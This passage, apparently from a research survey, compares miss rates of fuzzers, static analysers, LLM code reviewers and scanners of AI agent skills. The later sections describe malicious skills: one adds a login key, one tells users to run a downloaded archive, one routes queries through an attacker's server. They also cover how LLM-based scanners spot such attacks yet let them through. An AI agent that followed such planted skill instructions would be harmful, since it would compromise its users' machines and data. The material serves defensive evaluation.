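AFL probably used the second shortcut to find the bug. It succeeded only in the seven-day runs, after a median of about three days, while Angora typically needed 100 seconds. The first equation has the same weakness, since setting *x* to 1 and *y* to 0 leaves z = C. The three-variable trigger therefore slowed down simple fuzzers, but they could satisfy it without solving the equation as its designers had intended.

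Geng and colleagues compared such triggers with natural ones, using 2,669 artificial bugs, mostly from Rode0day and LAVA-M, and 80 publicly reported memory flaws. Among checks against a fixed value, 92% in LAVA-M and 87% in Rode0day involved a 32-bit integer, against 17% in the real programs. About half of the checks in the real programs involved a single character, which is much easier to guess. But the real programs had usually transformed the input first, for example by converting text into a number. They did so in 61.8% of cases, compared with 8% in Rode0day and none in LAVA-M.

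The researchers then changed the triggers in LAVA-M's `base64` and ran AFL on each version five times, for five hours per run. AFL found many more crashes when they used a realistic mix of comparisons, and none when they only added transformations. With both changes, it still found more than in the original program. LAVA-M had therefore made plain AFL look worse than more realistic triggers would have, while a dictionary made it look far better, so no single correction would turn a miss rate on LAVA-M into one for natural bugs.

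### Comparisons that depended on the setup

Fuzzing evaluations had problems besides the bugs they used. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found faults in every evaluation. Seventeen papers did not report how many times the researchers had run each fuzzer, which probably means they ran it once. Fuzzers make random choices, so two runs with identical settings can give very different results.

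To see whether this mattered, Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version which its developers had reported was better. They generally ran each configuration at least 30 times. The table gives the median number of crashes in `nm`, a program that lists the names in compiled code.

| Starting input | Time | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
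| One small valid file | 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| Three sampled files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Three sampled files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

AFLFast found far more crashes than AFL when both started from an empty file, and about as many when both started from a small valid one. With three sampled files, AFLFast had found more after six hours but fewer after 24, and both differences were statistically significant. Single runs could mislead even with the empty file, where one AFL run found about 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found only 800.

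Counting crashes is also a poor way to count bugs. AFL counts a crash as unique if it involves a new combination of jumps through the code, but one bug can crash a program by many routes. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 supposedly unique crashing inputs for another program, `cxxfilt`, and ran every input on 812 later versions of the program to see which repair stopped the crash. Nine bugs caused nearly all the crashes. AFLFast found significantly more crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.066).

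Planted bugs avoid this error because each one prints an identifying message before the crash, so Klees and colleagues still named LAVA-M among suitable targets, though they preferred real programs with known bugs. They also recommended runs of at least 24 hours, several starting files and statistical tests.

Many researchers did not follow this advice. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars et al., 2024) examined 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that 63% used no statistical test. Another problem was too few runs. With three runs of each fuzzer, the usual test for comparing two fuzzers cannot reach the 5% threshold. If the fuzzers are equally good, the six results can fall into 20 equally likely arrangements. In two of those, every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, so even that result has a 10% probability of occurring by chance.

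### What planted bugs can still do

Bundt and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using planted bugs. They argued that planting makes large test sets easy to build, and that the results can show what a particular fuzzer does well or badly, even if they don't predict how many natural bugs it will find.

In *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2019) generated 90 small programs, each with one bug and a known number of paths through the relevant code. In 12 hours, AFL found 86 of the bugs and AFLFast found 77. AFL ran out of time on the four it missed, but all 13 of AFLFast's misses had a different cause.

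To favour rare paths, AFLFast generates fewer new inputs from a file if earlier inputs have followed the same path many times. Once every path it knew had been used very often, the number of new inputs fell to zero, and AFLFast cycled through its files millions of times without running the program. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by setting a minimum number of inputs, and the modified fuzzer found 88 of the 90 bugs.

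In a second set of 15 programs, where the fuzzer had to match a fixed value of one to three bytes to reach the bug, AFLFast found nothing, the repaired version found five bugs and AFL found seven. The repair still did not make AFLFast better than AFL everywhere, and the researchers tested it on the same programs that had exposed the fault. But they could diagnose the fault only because they knew what the fuzzer had to get past to reach each bug. Even a single planted bug can help in this way. In *Fuzzing with AFL is an Art* (2016), Dolan-Gavitt describes finding a probable, though harmless, bug in AFL itself while investigating how it handled one LAVA bug.

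The usual alternative is to run a fuzzer on current software and count the new vulnerabilities it finds. These bugs are natural, but the total number in the software is unknown, so the count doesn't give a miss rate. The count can also be inflated. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 entries in a public vulnerability catalogue that 35 fuzzing papers had claimed as discoveries. Only 43% were valid and had been acknowledged or fixed by the software's developers. The developers had ignored another 20%, some of which were in projects abandoned years earlier.

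Planted bugs are also easy to replace. Klees and colleagues proposed a fixed set of programs for comparisons over time and a second set that changes often, possibly drawn from contests such as Rode0day. They also warned that fresh bugs are less effective against a tool that exploits the planting method. If LAVA plants a thousand bugs with new constants, the same script will extract the new constants.

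### Five ways a planted-bug benchmark misled

The problems with LAVA-M and its successors had separate causes, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

1. Recognisable artefacts: the planting method left traces that a tool could use without analysing the program. An evaluator can look for this before publishing a corpus by giving a very simple tool every constant, name or phrase that the method leaves behind. If the simple tool does well, a high score says little about a sophisticated one.

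2. Unrepresentative location: bugs close to the starting input make the miss rate too low for any tool that would have struggled to reach them elsewhere. They also conceal differences between tools, because a fuzzer that explores a program thoroughly gains no advantage over one that stays near the start.

3. Narrow fault types: LAVA-M contains only buffer overflows. These made up 76% of reports among the five most common kinds of memory flaw that Geng and colleagues counted, so they are a reasonable first choice for memory errors. They give no information about logic errors. They also led evaluators to choose a setup, without a memory checker, that could not detect many natural bugs.

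4. Weak baselines: a new tool can look like a breakthrough if its developers compare it with a badly configured old one. According to Schloegel and colleagues, 23% of the papers they reviewed left out a relevant competing fuzzer or even the fuzzer on which the new tool was based.

5. Reuse: researchers kept using LAVA-M after its designers had declared it nearly exhausted. It appeared in 26 of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, in recent years often only to allow comparison with older results. *Matryoshka* (2019), which presents another fuzzer that found almost every listed bug, acknowledges that LAVA-M could show whether the tool matched the best existing ones but could no longer show that it was better.

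## What did tools catch when tested on more realistic bugs?

After fuzzers found nearly all of LAVA-M's bugs using simple lists of constants, researchers looked for more realistic faults. Some put old bugs back into current software by hand. Others wrote a program that removes code resembling a security fix, or made many thousands of small changes and counted how many the tools detected. Each method lacks something LAVA had, either the ability to plant bugs with little effort or proof that every planted bug does harm.

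### Putting old bugs back by hand

In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) took 118 bugs that developers had fixed in seven widely used programs, including SQLite and the encryption library OpenSSL, and put them back into the latest versions. For each bug, they reversed the fix, used the bug report to work out exactly when the fault occurs, and added a line of code just before the fault to record what happens there.

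Suppose a program divides by `a * b`. The bug counts as reached if the added line records that the program got to this point, and as triggered if the line also records that `a` or `b` was zero. It counts as detected only if the fuzzer or a memory checker flags an error.

If the added line were an `if` statement, it would create a new branch, which would guide fuzzers that look for new branches towards the trigger. Magma therefore computes the condition every time and writes the result to memory without branching. It also stops recording after the first triggered bug, because a program that has overwritten its own memory may then meet the conditions for other bugs that the input alone would not have triggered.

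Seven fuzzers each ran ten times for 24 hours on every program. Together they reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. Only 54 of the 118 have a known input that triggers them. The seven fuzzers together missed 20% of those 54, and no single fuzzer missed less than 31%. Together they missed 64% of all 118, but some of the bugs without a known triggering input may be impossible to trigger in the current code. The 20% is probably too low, because when a bug report came without a triggering input, the researchers ran fuzzers to find one, so bugs that are hard for fuzzers tended to be left out of the 54.

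Reaching a bug was often easier than triggering it. The fuzzers reached one OpenSSL bug within ten seconds but needed up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. A list of constants is also less useful here than it was against LAVA, as a bug in the image library libpng shows. The program multiplies an image's width by its number of colour channels, adds 1 and later divides by the result. With three channels and a width of `0x55555555`, the product is 2³² − 1. Adding 1 gives 2³², which a 32-bit number cannot hold, so the result wraps round to zero and the division fails. The width appears nowhere in the program. Only three of the seven fuzzers triggered this bug, and the fastest was a version of AFL with symbolic execution, which can solve for the width.

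Another libpng bug leaves two records of the same colour table with different sizes. The program doesn't crash and memory checkers report no error, so a fuzzer can trigger the bug without detecting it.

Magma's drawbacks are the manual work it requires and its small set of bugs, although two undergraduates with no background in software security added more than 60 bugs in one semester.

### Removing code that looks like a fix

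Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *FixReverter*, automated the reversal. They studied 814 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and found that 170 of the fixes followed at least one of three patterns:

- The new code checks a value and leaves early if the value is invalid (155 fixes).
- It corrects a value before use, for example by cutting an oversized length down to the maximum (16 fixes).
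- It adds a condition to an existing check, so that a risky block runs less often (9 fixes).

FixReverter searches a program for code with one of these shapes and disables it. A typical target is `if (oheader == NULL) continue;`, which skips an item whose memory address is missing. The next line uses that address, so without the check the program may crash. This line was a security fix, but FixReverter also disables code that only looks like one.

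Before disabling a check, the tool analyses the code to see whether a run could reach it and whether the unchecked value could flow into a memory access. In ten programs, this analysis cut about 28,000 candidate places to about 8,000. The team then dropped 102 that caused crashes on ordinary starting files, which left 7,910 planted bugs.

Five fuzzers each ran three times for 24 hours per program. Together they reached 1,927 of the bugs and triggered 638. An input triggered a bug if it met the condition the missing check would have caught. To find out which bugs had caused a crash, Zhang and colleagues reran the crashing input with the triggered bugs switched on one at a time, then in twos and threes. They found 219 bugs that could cause a crash alone and 221 combinations of bugs that could cause one together.

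Together, the five fuzzers found 219 of the 7,910 bugs, or 2.8%. Their true recall is unknown because the code analysis shows only that each bug might cause a crash, not how many really can. Measuring each fuzzer against the 219 bugs is safer. AFL++, an improved version of AFL, typically found 146 of them and missed a third, while the weakest fuzzer found 108 and missed about half. These are minimum miss rates because they leave out any bug that all five fuzzers missed.

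Like LAVA, FixReverter can generate a new set of bugs on demand, but it does not prove that each one can be triggered. The bugs also cover a narrow range of faults, since 85% are missing early exits.

### Making every small change

In mutation analysis, an evaluator makes every possible small change of certain kinds to a program, such as replacing `<` with `>=` or adding 16 to a limit, without trying to imitate past bugs. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the share of mutants that a set of tests detects is its mutation score. The method assumes that tests which catch small faults will also catch most of the complex faults that contain them. It requires only something to alter and tests to run, so evaluators can also apply it to agents.

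Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, made 141,278 mutants from seven test targets and ran four fuzzers on them. They counted a mutant as detected if a fuzzer found an input that the original program handled normally but that made the mutant fail. The best fuzzer, AFL++, reached 30.9% of the mutants and detected 8.8%, a miss rate of 91%.

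Some of these mutants were impossible to detect with any test. For example, if a program computes an answer only when it can't find a stored one, a mutant that skips the lookup gives the same answers more slowly. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant. No general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants, so a mutation score of 100% is usually impossible.

Equivalent mutants explain only a little of the 91%, however. Görz and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen mutants that had survived 24 hours of fuzzing. Eleven were equivalent and five might have crashed on the right input. The other 84 behaved differently from the original but were unlikely to crash, and the fuzzers were set up to detect crashes. The four fuzzers together reached 44,816 mutants and detected 13,053. If 5% of the survivors could crash, the fuzzers missed only about 11% of the crash-capable mutants they reached.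 This is a rough estimate because it rests on five cases, but it shows that much of the miss rate comes from faults the tools could not detect.

The mutants bear some relation to real flaws, since 71 of 100 recently published vulnerabilities matched a change that the method can make. But evaluating one fuzzer took about four years of processor time, even after the researchers combined mutants to save runs.

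| | Planted | Reached | Triggered | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma, seven fuzzers | 118 | 74 | 43 | not given |
| FixReverter, five fuzzers | 7,910 | 1,927 | 638 | 219 alone |
| Mutation analysis, four fuzzers | 141,278 | 44,816 | not recorded | 13,053 |

### Static analysers on real vulnerabilities

A static analyser needs only code, so an evaluator can test it on real vulnerabilities without finding inputs that trigger them. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) collected 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. Half the snapshots contained a known vulnerability, and the rest were fixed versions. They counted a snapshot as flagged if the analyser raised at least one relevant warning in the files that the fix had changed.

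| Analyser | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 53.5% | 47.9% |
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 92.9% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 79.3% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 89.8% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 91.5% | 8.9% |

All of these except the 2024 release of Infer flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code. CodeQL's miss rate fell by almost 14 percentage points in five years, but its false-positive rate rose by the same amount, so the newer release flags more code without being better at distinguishing vulnerable code from fixed code.

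Even these miss rates are probably too low, because a warning about anything in the right file counted as a find. For example, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow in one version of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, but the actual vulnerability involved an empty header field. The same warning appeared after the developers had fixed the vulnerability. Tang and colleagues examined the cases behind the largest drops in score and found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of 620 Infer warnings involved a line that the fix changed. They chose these cases for being extreme, so the shares may be higher elsewhere. Some "false positives" may also be real defects that nobody has reported.

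Analysers also missed many real bugs in the earlier studies that Tang and colleagues review. Lipp and colleagues (2022) found that analysers missed between 47% and 80% of 192 vulnerabilities. Habib and Pradel (2018) found that analysers caught only a small fraction of 594 bugs. In another study, seven Java tools together missed 70.9% of the bugs.

The lowest miss rate on Juliet's small artificial programs was 44%, which is lower than any in the table, although the scoring rules were different. The contrast is clearer in how well the tools told flawed code from sound code. Discrimination on Juliet was 45% to 93%, while most of the analysers tested on real code did no better than chance.

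*An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) reviews earlier work reporting that analysers miss most real defects because no rule targets them or because they are specific to one kind of software. Sometimes the tool doesn't analyse the code properly. Every Semgrep run in Tang and colleagues' study reported success, but 79% of the cases came with warnings that the tool had failed to parse some code or had run out of time.

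Toolmakers' own tests rarely reveal such problems. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that researchers had evaluated nearly all of them on custom benchmarks. Only 11.8% of the analysers were reported to have detected any exploitable vulnerabilities.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that combine language models with fuzzers and other tools to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Cen Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects for the final. They modelled most of these on past flaws but wrote them by hand so that a language model could not have memorised them. To prove a find, a system had to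 submit an input that triggered the vulnerability.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 bugs, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Their combined miss rate was 14%, and each system missed more on its own. At the semifinal a year earlier, the competitors had found 37%.

The 14% miss rate was originally 23%. Axios reported DARPA's first figure, that the finalists had found 77% of 70 planted bugs. DARPA then reviewed its records and corrected the number of planted bugs to 63. The finalists had still found 54, so the miss rate fell only because DARPA had miscounted the bugs it planted.

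To see how hard the challenge was, Cen Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the same programs, under ideal conditions. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities: 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats. The finalists found 22 of the 29 that the fuzzers missed. The researchers credit most of this advantage to language models, which could work out a file format from the source code or reason through a text encoding. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had information about which lines had recently changed, which greatly narrowed the search.

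Individual systems still missed many bugs that plain fuzzing could find, mostly for practical reasons:

- Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably put two of the leading systems out of action.
- One bug crashed its program only on the second run. Systems that checked each input once threw away a correct answer, while the organisers ran each input 100 times.
- Five separate overflows occurred in the same function, and some systems merged them as duplicates.

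A low score could therefore reflect weak detection or a full disk, and the competition's logs were not detailed enough to tell which. The miss rate measures the whole system as it ran, which is what a user would experience, but it is poor evidence of what the underlying models can do.

The systems also found natural vulnerabilities in the same software. DARPA (2024) reported one at the semifinal, in SQLite. It announced 18 right after the final, and Cen Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. These findings are much better evidence of practical value than the Rode0day programs were, but the total number of natural vulnerabilities is unknown, so we can't check whether the systems' miss rate on them was near 14%.

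### Language models that only read the code

The systems in the challenge could run a program to confirm a suspected bug, but a language model that reviews code in a single pass can only read it. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, presents a 2026 test of 12 models on 9,695 pieces of code, about half of them vulnerable. The rest look dangerous but contain a protection that blocks the attack. The test used two prompts, one asking directly for a verdict and the other asking for proof of an exploit.

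| Model | Miss rate, direct | False positives, direct | Miss rate, proof | False positives, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.2% | 41.5% | 16.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 92.5% | 23.1% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5% | 81.0% | 33.6% | 10.1% |
| Mistral Large | 0.0% | 99.0% | 20.6% | 49.3% |

With the direct prompt, Mistral Large missed nothing because it labeled almost everything vulnerable. Asking for proof reduced false alarms and increased misses for every model in the test, so changing the prompt's wording had much the same effect as changing a detection threshold. No model got both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate below 10% with either prompt.

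These rates should not be applied to ordinary code, because AWS wrote the samples with the help of models and discarded any that leading models found easy. The models also had no tools and only one attempt. A scanner that can run code or check its own findings might do much better. The 12 models tested did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

### Scoring one tool against another

Labelling bugs takes a lot of work, and some evaluators use an existing tool's findings as the answer key. Snyk (2026), which sells a static analyser called Snyk Code, ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications and scored them against the 44 problems that Snyk Code had reported. The best configuration found 81% of these. Snyk Code scored 100% because the answer key was its own findings. Snyk acknowledges that this key is "circular if treated as a universal truth set" and says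 that the scores measure agreement, not accuracy.

One application builds a database command by adding the user's input to the end of `DELETE FROM todos WHERE id =`. An attacker could type extra commands there, a flaw known as SQL injection. The Claude models reported it in all 25 runs, but Snyk Code had not, so the scoring counted a probable vulnerability as an unmatched finding. The models also reported SQL injection in all 25 runs on another application, but they were wrong because its code only printed the command and never sent it to a database. The scoring counted these false reports as unmatched too.

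A made-up example shows how wrong such a score can be. Suppose the applications contain 60 real flaws, and the reference tool reports 44 of them and nothing else. A second tool finds 36 of those 44, plus 12 of the 16 that the reference tool missed.

| | Scored against the reference tool | Scored against all 60 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Reference tool, miss rate | 0% | 27% |
| Second tool, miss rate | 18% | 20% |
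| Second tool, precision | 75% | 100% |

The second tool is better on the full list but looks worse on both measures when the reference tool's findings are used as the answer key. The second tool's measured miss rate happens to be nearly right, but it would be far too low if both tools missed the same flaws, because any flaw the reference tool misses is left out of the denominator.

Snyk also ran each configuration five times on identical code. Of the 158 findings that matched the reference list, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 findings outside the list appeared only once. The miss rate of a language-model scanner can therefore vary between runs, and a single scan cannot show whether the model misses a flaw every time or only sometimes.

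## How much do scanners of agent skills miss?

Most code scanners look for programmers' mistakes, but a skill scanner has to find harm that somebody planned and probably disguised. The harmful part is often written in plain English.

The main file in a skill is `SKILL.md`, which holds a name, a short description and instructions for a task. When a user's request matches the description, the agent loads the instructions and follows them with the user's own permissions. An attacker can put harmful steps in a skill's code or in its instructions, and Yang and colleagues give an example of each. One weather skill includes a command that adds a new key to the computer's list of trusted keys, so that whoever holds the key can log in later. A skill for analysing lost Bitcoin instead uses its instructions, which tell Windows users to download a password-protected archive and run the program inside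 before they start.

### How the scanners work

Yang and colleagues tested four scanners that public hubs use and two community tools that had done well in earlier benchmarks.

Like ClawHub-Mod, skillscan-security uses only rules. Some match single suspicious patterns, and others match combinations, such as reading a password and contacting the internet in the same skill. It blocks a skill if certain rules match or if the combined score of its findings reaches 70.

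Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's skillspector can use rules alone or combine them with a language model. skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into one prompt, uses the model to look for security problems and merges the results with the findings from its rules. The model can add findings or raise their severity, but it cannot remove any. skillspector first uses the model to look for specific problems, such as a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. A second round of model calls then reviews all the findings, including those from the rules, and drops any that the model cannot confirm.

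The remaining two scanners rely on a model throughout. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard is an agent that explores the files, audits them and then reviews its own findings. It subtracts points from 100 for each finding it keeps, and Yang and colleagues counted a score of 60 or less as a block. The other scanner, skill-vetter, is itself a skill, a written procedure for a coding agent to follow. The researchers ran it in Claude Code, which could read and search the files but not execute them.

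### Results on 1,477 skills

Of the 886 malicious skills in the test, benchmark designers wrote 643 and the rest had appeared on public hubs. Yang and colleagues checked the labels of 350 hub skills by hand and confirmed only 243 as malicious. They left out skills whose intent was unclear or that had a legitimate purpose but risky behaviour. They ran each model-based scanner once with each of three models: Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

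Each cell below gives the miss rate followed by the false-positive rate.

| Scanner | Rules alone | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | 92.6% / 0.0% | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 14.9% / 50.4% | – | – | – |
| skill-scanner | 63.9% / 12.0% | 4.9% / 17.8% | 5.9% / 17.6% | 11.9% / 16.6% |
| skillspector | 48.0% / 17.3% | 31.3% / 7.0% | 14.2% / 10.3% | 5.8% / 22.2% |
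| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 12.5% / 13.6% | 20.2% / 7.3% | 13.9% / 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | – | 7.0% / 6.3% | 7.6% / 7.1% | 5.4% / 30.8% |

skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 missed the fewest malicious skills, 43 of 886, but blocked more than one in six benign ones. skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best balance, with 62 misses and 37 false alarms. No configuration had both rates below 6%.

Among the rule-based modes, only skillscan-security had a low miss rate (14.9%), and it blocked half of the benign skills. The 14.9% excludes 53 skills, all malicious, on which the scanner failed with an error such as a timeout. If a hub let those skills through, the miss rate would be 20%.

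Adding a model to skill-scanner cut its misses from 566 to between 43 and 105, depending on the model. The scanner's false-positive rate could not fall, because the model cannot remove findings. In skillspector, where the model can remove findings, false positives fell with two of the models and rose with GPT-5.4.

A more expensive model did not reliably help. When skill-vetter used GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, its misses fell from 62 to 48, but its false alarms rose from 37 to 182. GPT-5.4 also cost about 51 cents per skill, compared with a tenth of a cent for Qwen3.6. Changing the model had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for an alarm. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, which might reduce both misses and false alarms.

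The miss rate and the false-positive rate would probably both be higher on a real hub. Almost three quarters of the malicious skills came from benchmark designers, and scanners tended to do worse on skills from hubs. The corpus's benign skills also don't include the risky but legitimate ones found on a hub. Yang and colleagues collected skillspector's published verdicts on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. That is at least twice its false-positive rate in the test, although some of those warnings may concern real security weaknesses.

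### Attacks that a scanner found and let through

To find out where detection failed, Yang and colleagues compared each scanner's reports and logs with the malicious content in the skills it missed. The table omits ClawHub-Mod, whose rules failed to match the attack in nearly all of its misses. The rows for model-based scanners combine the runs with all three models, so one skill can count up to three times.

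| Scanner | Misses | Attack not identified | Identified but not blocked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skillscan-security, rules | 124 | 92 | 27 | 5 |
| skill-scanner, rules | 566 | 426 | 134 | 6 |
| skillspector, rules | 425 | 282 | 139 | 4 |
| skill-scanner, with model | 200 | 66 | 119 | 15 |
| skillspector, with model | 454 | 134 | 312 | 8 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 412 | 47 | 352 | 13 |
| skill-vetter | 177 | 16 | 151 | 10 |

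"Other" covers labelling errors and files that a scanner skipped.

Rules usually failed because none of them matched the attack. skill-scanner has no rule against adding a login key, so using rules alone, it passed the weather skill. skillspector has such a rule and reported the key. More rules would catch more attacks of this kind, but they would do little to catch the Bitcoin skill, which has no command to match.

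When the scanners ran with a model, most of the attacks they missed were ones they had identified but not blocked. For example, a skill called `project-init` contains a hook that downloads code from the internet and runs it. skill-vetter identified the hook and advised the user to remove it or check the remote code before installing, but it did not block the skill. Anyone who looked only at the verdict would have installed the skill with the hook in place.

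Skill-vetter let through 151 attacks it had identified. Its most common stated reason, given in 92 cases, was that the folder held no executable code. AI-Infra-Guard gave the same reason 90 times. It dismissed another 120 findings as outside its scope, including instructions in a financial skill to bias company valuations, which it classed as a compliance issue. In 29 cases it identified the attack early but left it out of the final report without explanation.

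skillspector also had a gap between its two halves. Its prompts tell the model not to report patterns that the rules are supposed to cover. When the rules failed to match such a pattern, neither half reported it.

Blocking on every finding would not solve the problem. When skillscan-security missed an attack that uploads customer data, it did report undeclared network access, but only at medium severity. Blocking on that finding would stop 48.3% of malicious skills, but also 29.3% of benign ones.

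### Repairing the prompt

Yang and colleagues tried to correct these errors by adding two sets of instructions to skill-vetter. One told the model not to dismiss an attack it had identified on the grounds that the skill contained no code, the harm would come later or somebody could remove the dangerous part. The other aimed to reduce false alarms by requiring evidence in the skill itself, not hypothetical misuse.

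They tested the new prompt on skills they had not used before, with three runs per model. On 300 of these skills from MalSkillBench, one of the original datasets, GPT-5.4's average number of false alarms fell from 66.3 to 8.7, and its average number of misses fell from 10.7 to 6.3. On SkillTrustBench, another original dataset, false alarms also fell, but misses rose slightly with two of the three models.

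The hardest test used SkillSafetyBench, which had played no part in the analysis of failures. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Misses out of 154, old prompt | New prompt | False alarms out of 112, old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 109.3 | 114.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 103.0 | 65.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

The new prompt removed more than a third of the misses with DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4 but failed with Qwen3.6, whose miss rate rose from 71% to 74%. This may be because instructions against dismissing an attack cannot help a model that does not notice the attack. GPT-5.4 with the new prompt had the best result but still missed 21% of these skills.

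### Evidence from running the skill

All six scanners read a skill without running it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evidence from a trial run helps. Its 700 skills included 300 from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a corpus of 3,944 malicious skills, 703 of which were found on ClawHub and checked by hand. The study used 560 skills to set thresholds and develop its own detector, and kept 80 malicious and 60 benign ones for the final test.

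The detector gives a group of language-model agents the skill's text, a list of matches from 58,674 pattern rules, and the results of a sandbox test. In the sandbox, a sealed environment, Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill for up to five minutes with dummy inputs. Claude carries out only the harmless steps and records any dangerous request it skips, such as sending credentials to a server. Other programs log the files, processes and network connections involved.

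| Configuration | Missed, of 80 | Wrongly flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (Microsoft's rules for code packages) | 54 (68%) | 17 (28%) |
| YARA (general malware patterns) | 7 (9%) | 49 (82%) |
| skill-scanner, no model | 7 (9%) | 33 (55%) |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3 8B | 12 (15%) | 40 (67%) |
| New detector, skill text only | 26 (33%) | 21 (35%) |
| New detector, text and rule matches | 52 (65%) | 3 (5%) |
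| New detector, text and sandbox | 17 (21%) | 5 (8%) |
| New detector, all evidence | 12 (15%) | 5 (8%) |

The last four rows use the same models, so the differences between them come mainly from the evidence. Sandbox results reduced both misses and false alarms. Rule matches on their own doubled the misses but nearly eliminated false alarms. Combined with sandbox results, they helped the agents catch five more malicious skills.

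The comparison with skill-scanner is weaker because the new detector used a model with 122 billion parameters for its main decisions, while skill-scanner used one with 8 billion. The two skill-scanner rows also don't show that adding a model made the scanner worse, because they define a block differently. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a single alert of any severity as a block when skill-scanner ran without the model, but used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe when it ran with the model.

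Twelve misses among only 80 malicious skills are consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 24%. The researchers ran each skill in the sandbox once, and a skill that waits for a particular date or a real password might do nothing suspicious in five minutes. They also developed their detector on skills from the same sources as the test, which gave it an advantage.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in a larger collection of 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, where existing scanners raised fewer false alarms only by catching far fewer malicious skills.

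### Disguised attacks on public hubs

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) searched 134,934 skills on three public marketplaces for malicious ones. Their method uses attention, the weights that a language model gives to different parts of a text. They reasoned that a planted instruction can work only if it draws a model's attention, so they had a small model rank the passages in each skill by attention and a larger one, DeepSeek-V4, judge the top five. For comparison, they also had DeepSeek-V4 judge each skill in full.

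Two reviewers examined 359 of the flagged skills. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were offensive security tools and 27 were false alarms. They could not settle the other 121. Of the malicious skills, the purpose of 49 was stated openly, often with words such as "stealer" in the title. The other 82 were disguised as ordinary tools.

| Method | Missed, of 49 overt skills | Missed, of 82 disguised skills |
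|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 on the full text | 5 (10%) | 45 (55%) |
| DeepSeek-V4 on five passages | 8 (16%) | 14 (17%) |

The model missed disguised attacks more than five times as often as overt ones when it judged the full text. Etteib and colleagues think that pages of harmless documentation make the malicious parts harder to detect. One disguised skill offers to analyse stocks but sends every request through a server named in a single line of its configuration. Whoever controls the server can read the user's queries and alter the answers. Selecting passages for the model to judge helped with this kind of attack, but it missed some short installation commands because the software did not separate them from the surrounding text.

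These miss rates are minimums because they leave out any attack that both methods missed. In the laboratory test, the researchers planted the attacks themselves, so no attack went uncounted. The five-passage method missed 10 of 21 malicious skills in that test and raised no false alarms.

Etteib and colleagues also ran skillspector and skill-scanner on 65 of the malicious skills. skillspector missed 52 (80%) and skill-scanner missed 55 (85%). The five-passage method missed three, but the comparison favours it because the sample came from skills that the researchers' own system had flagged. The five-passage method also wrongly flagged seven of the 13 benign skills, compared with one for skillspector and none for skill-scanner. Seven of the 65 malicious skills were disguised. skillspector caught none of these and skill-scanner caught one, but both also missed most of the overt attacks, so the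 results do not show that disguise was the main difficulty.

### Scanners of tool servers

Agents also get tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside programs. A server sends the agent a list of tools with descriptions, and the agent chooses from the list without access to the tools' code. A scanner that checks only the descriptions doesn't examine the code either.

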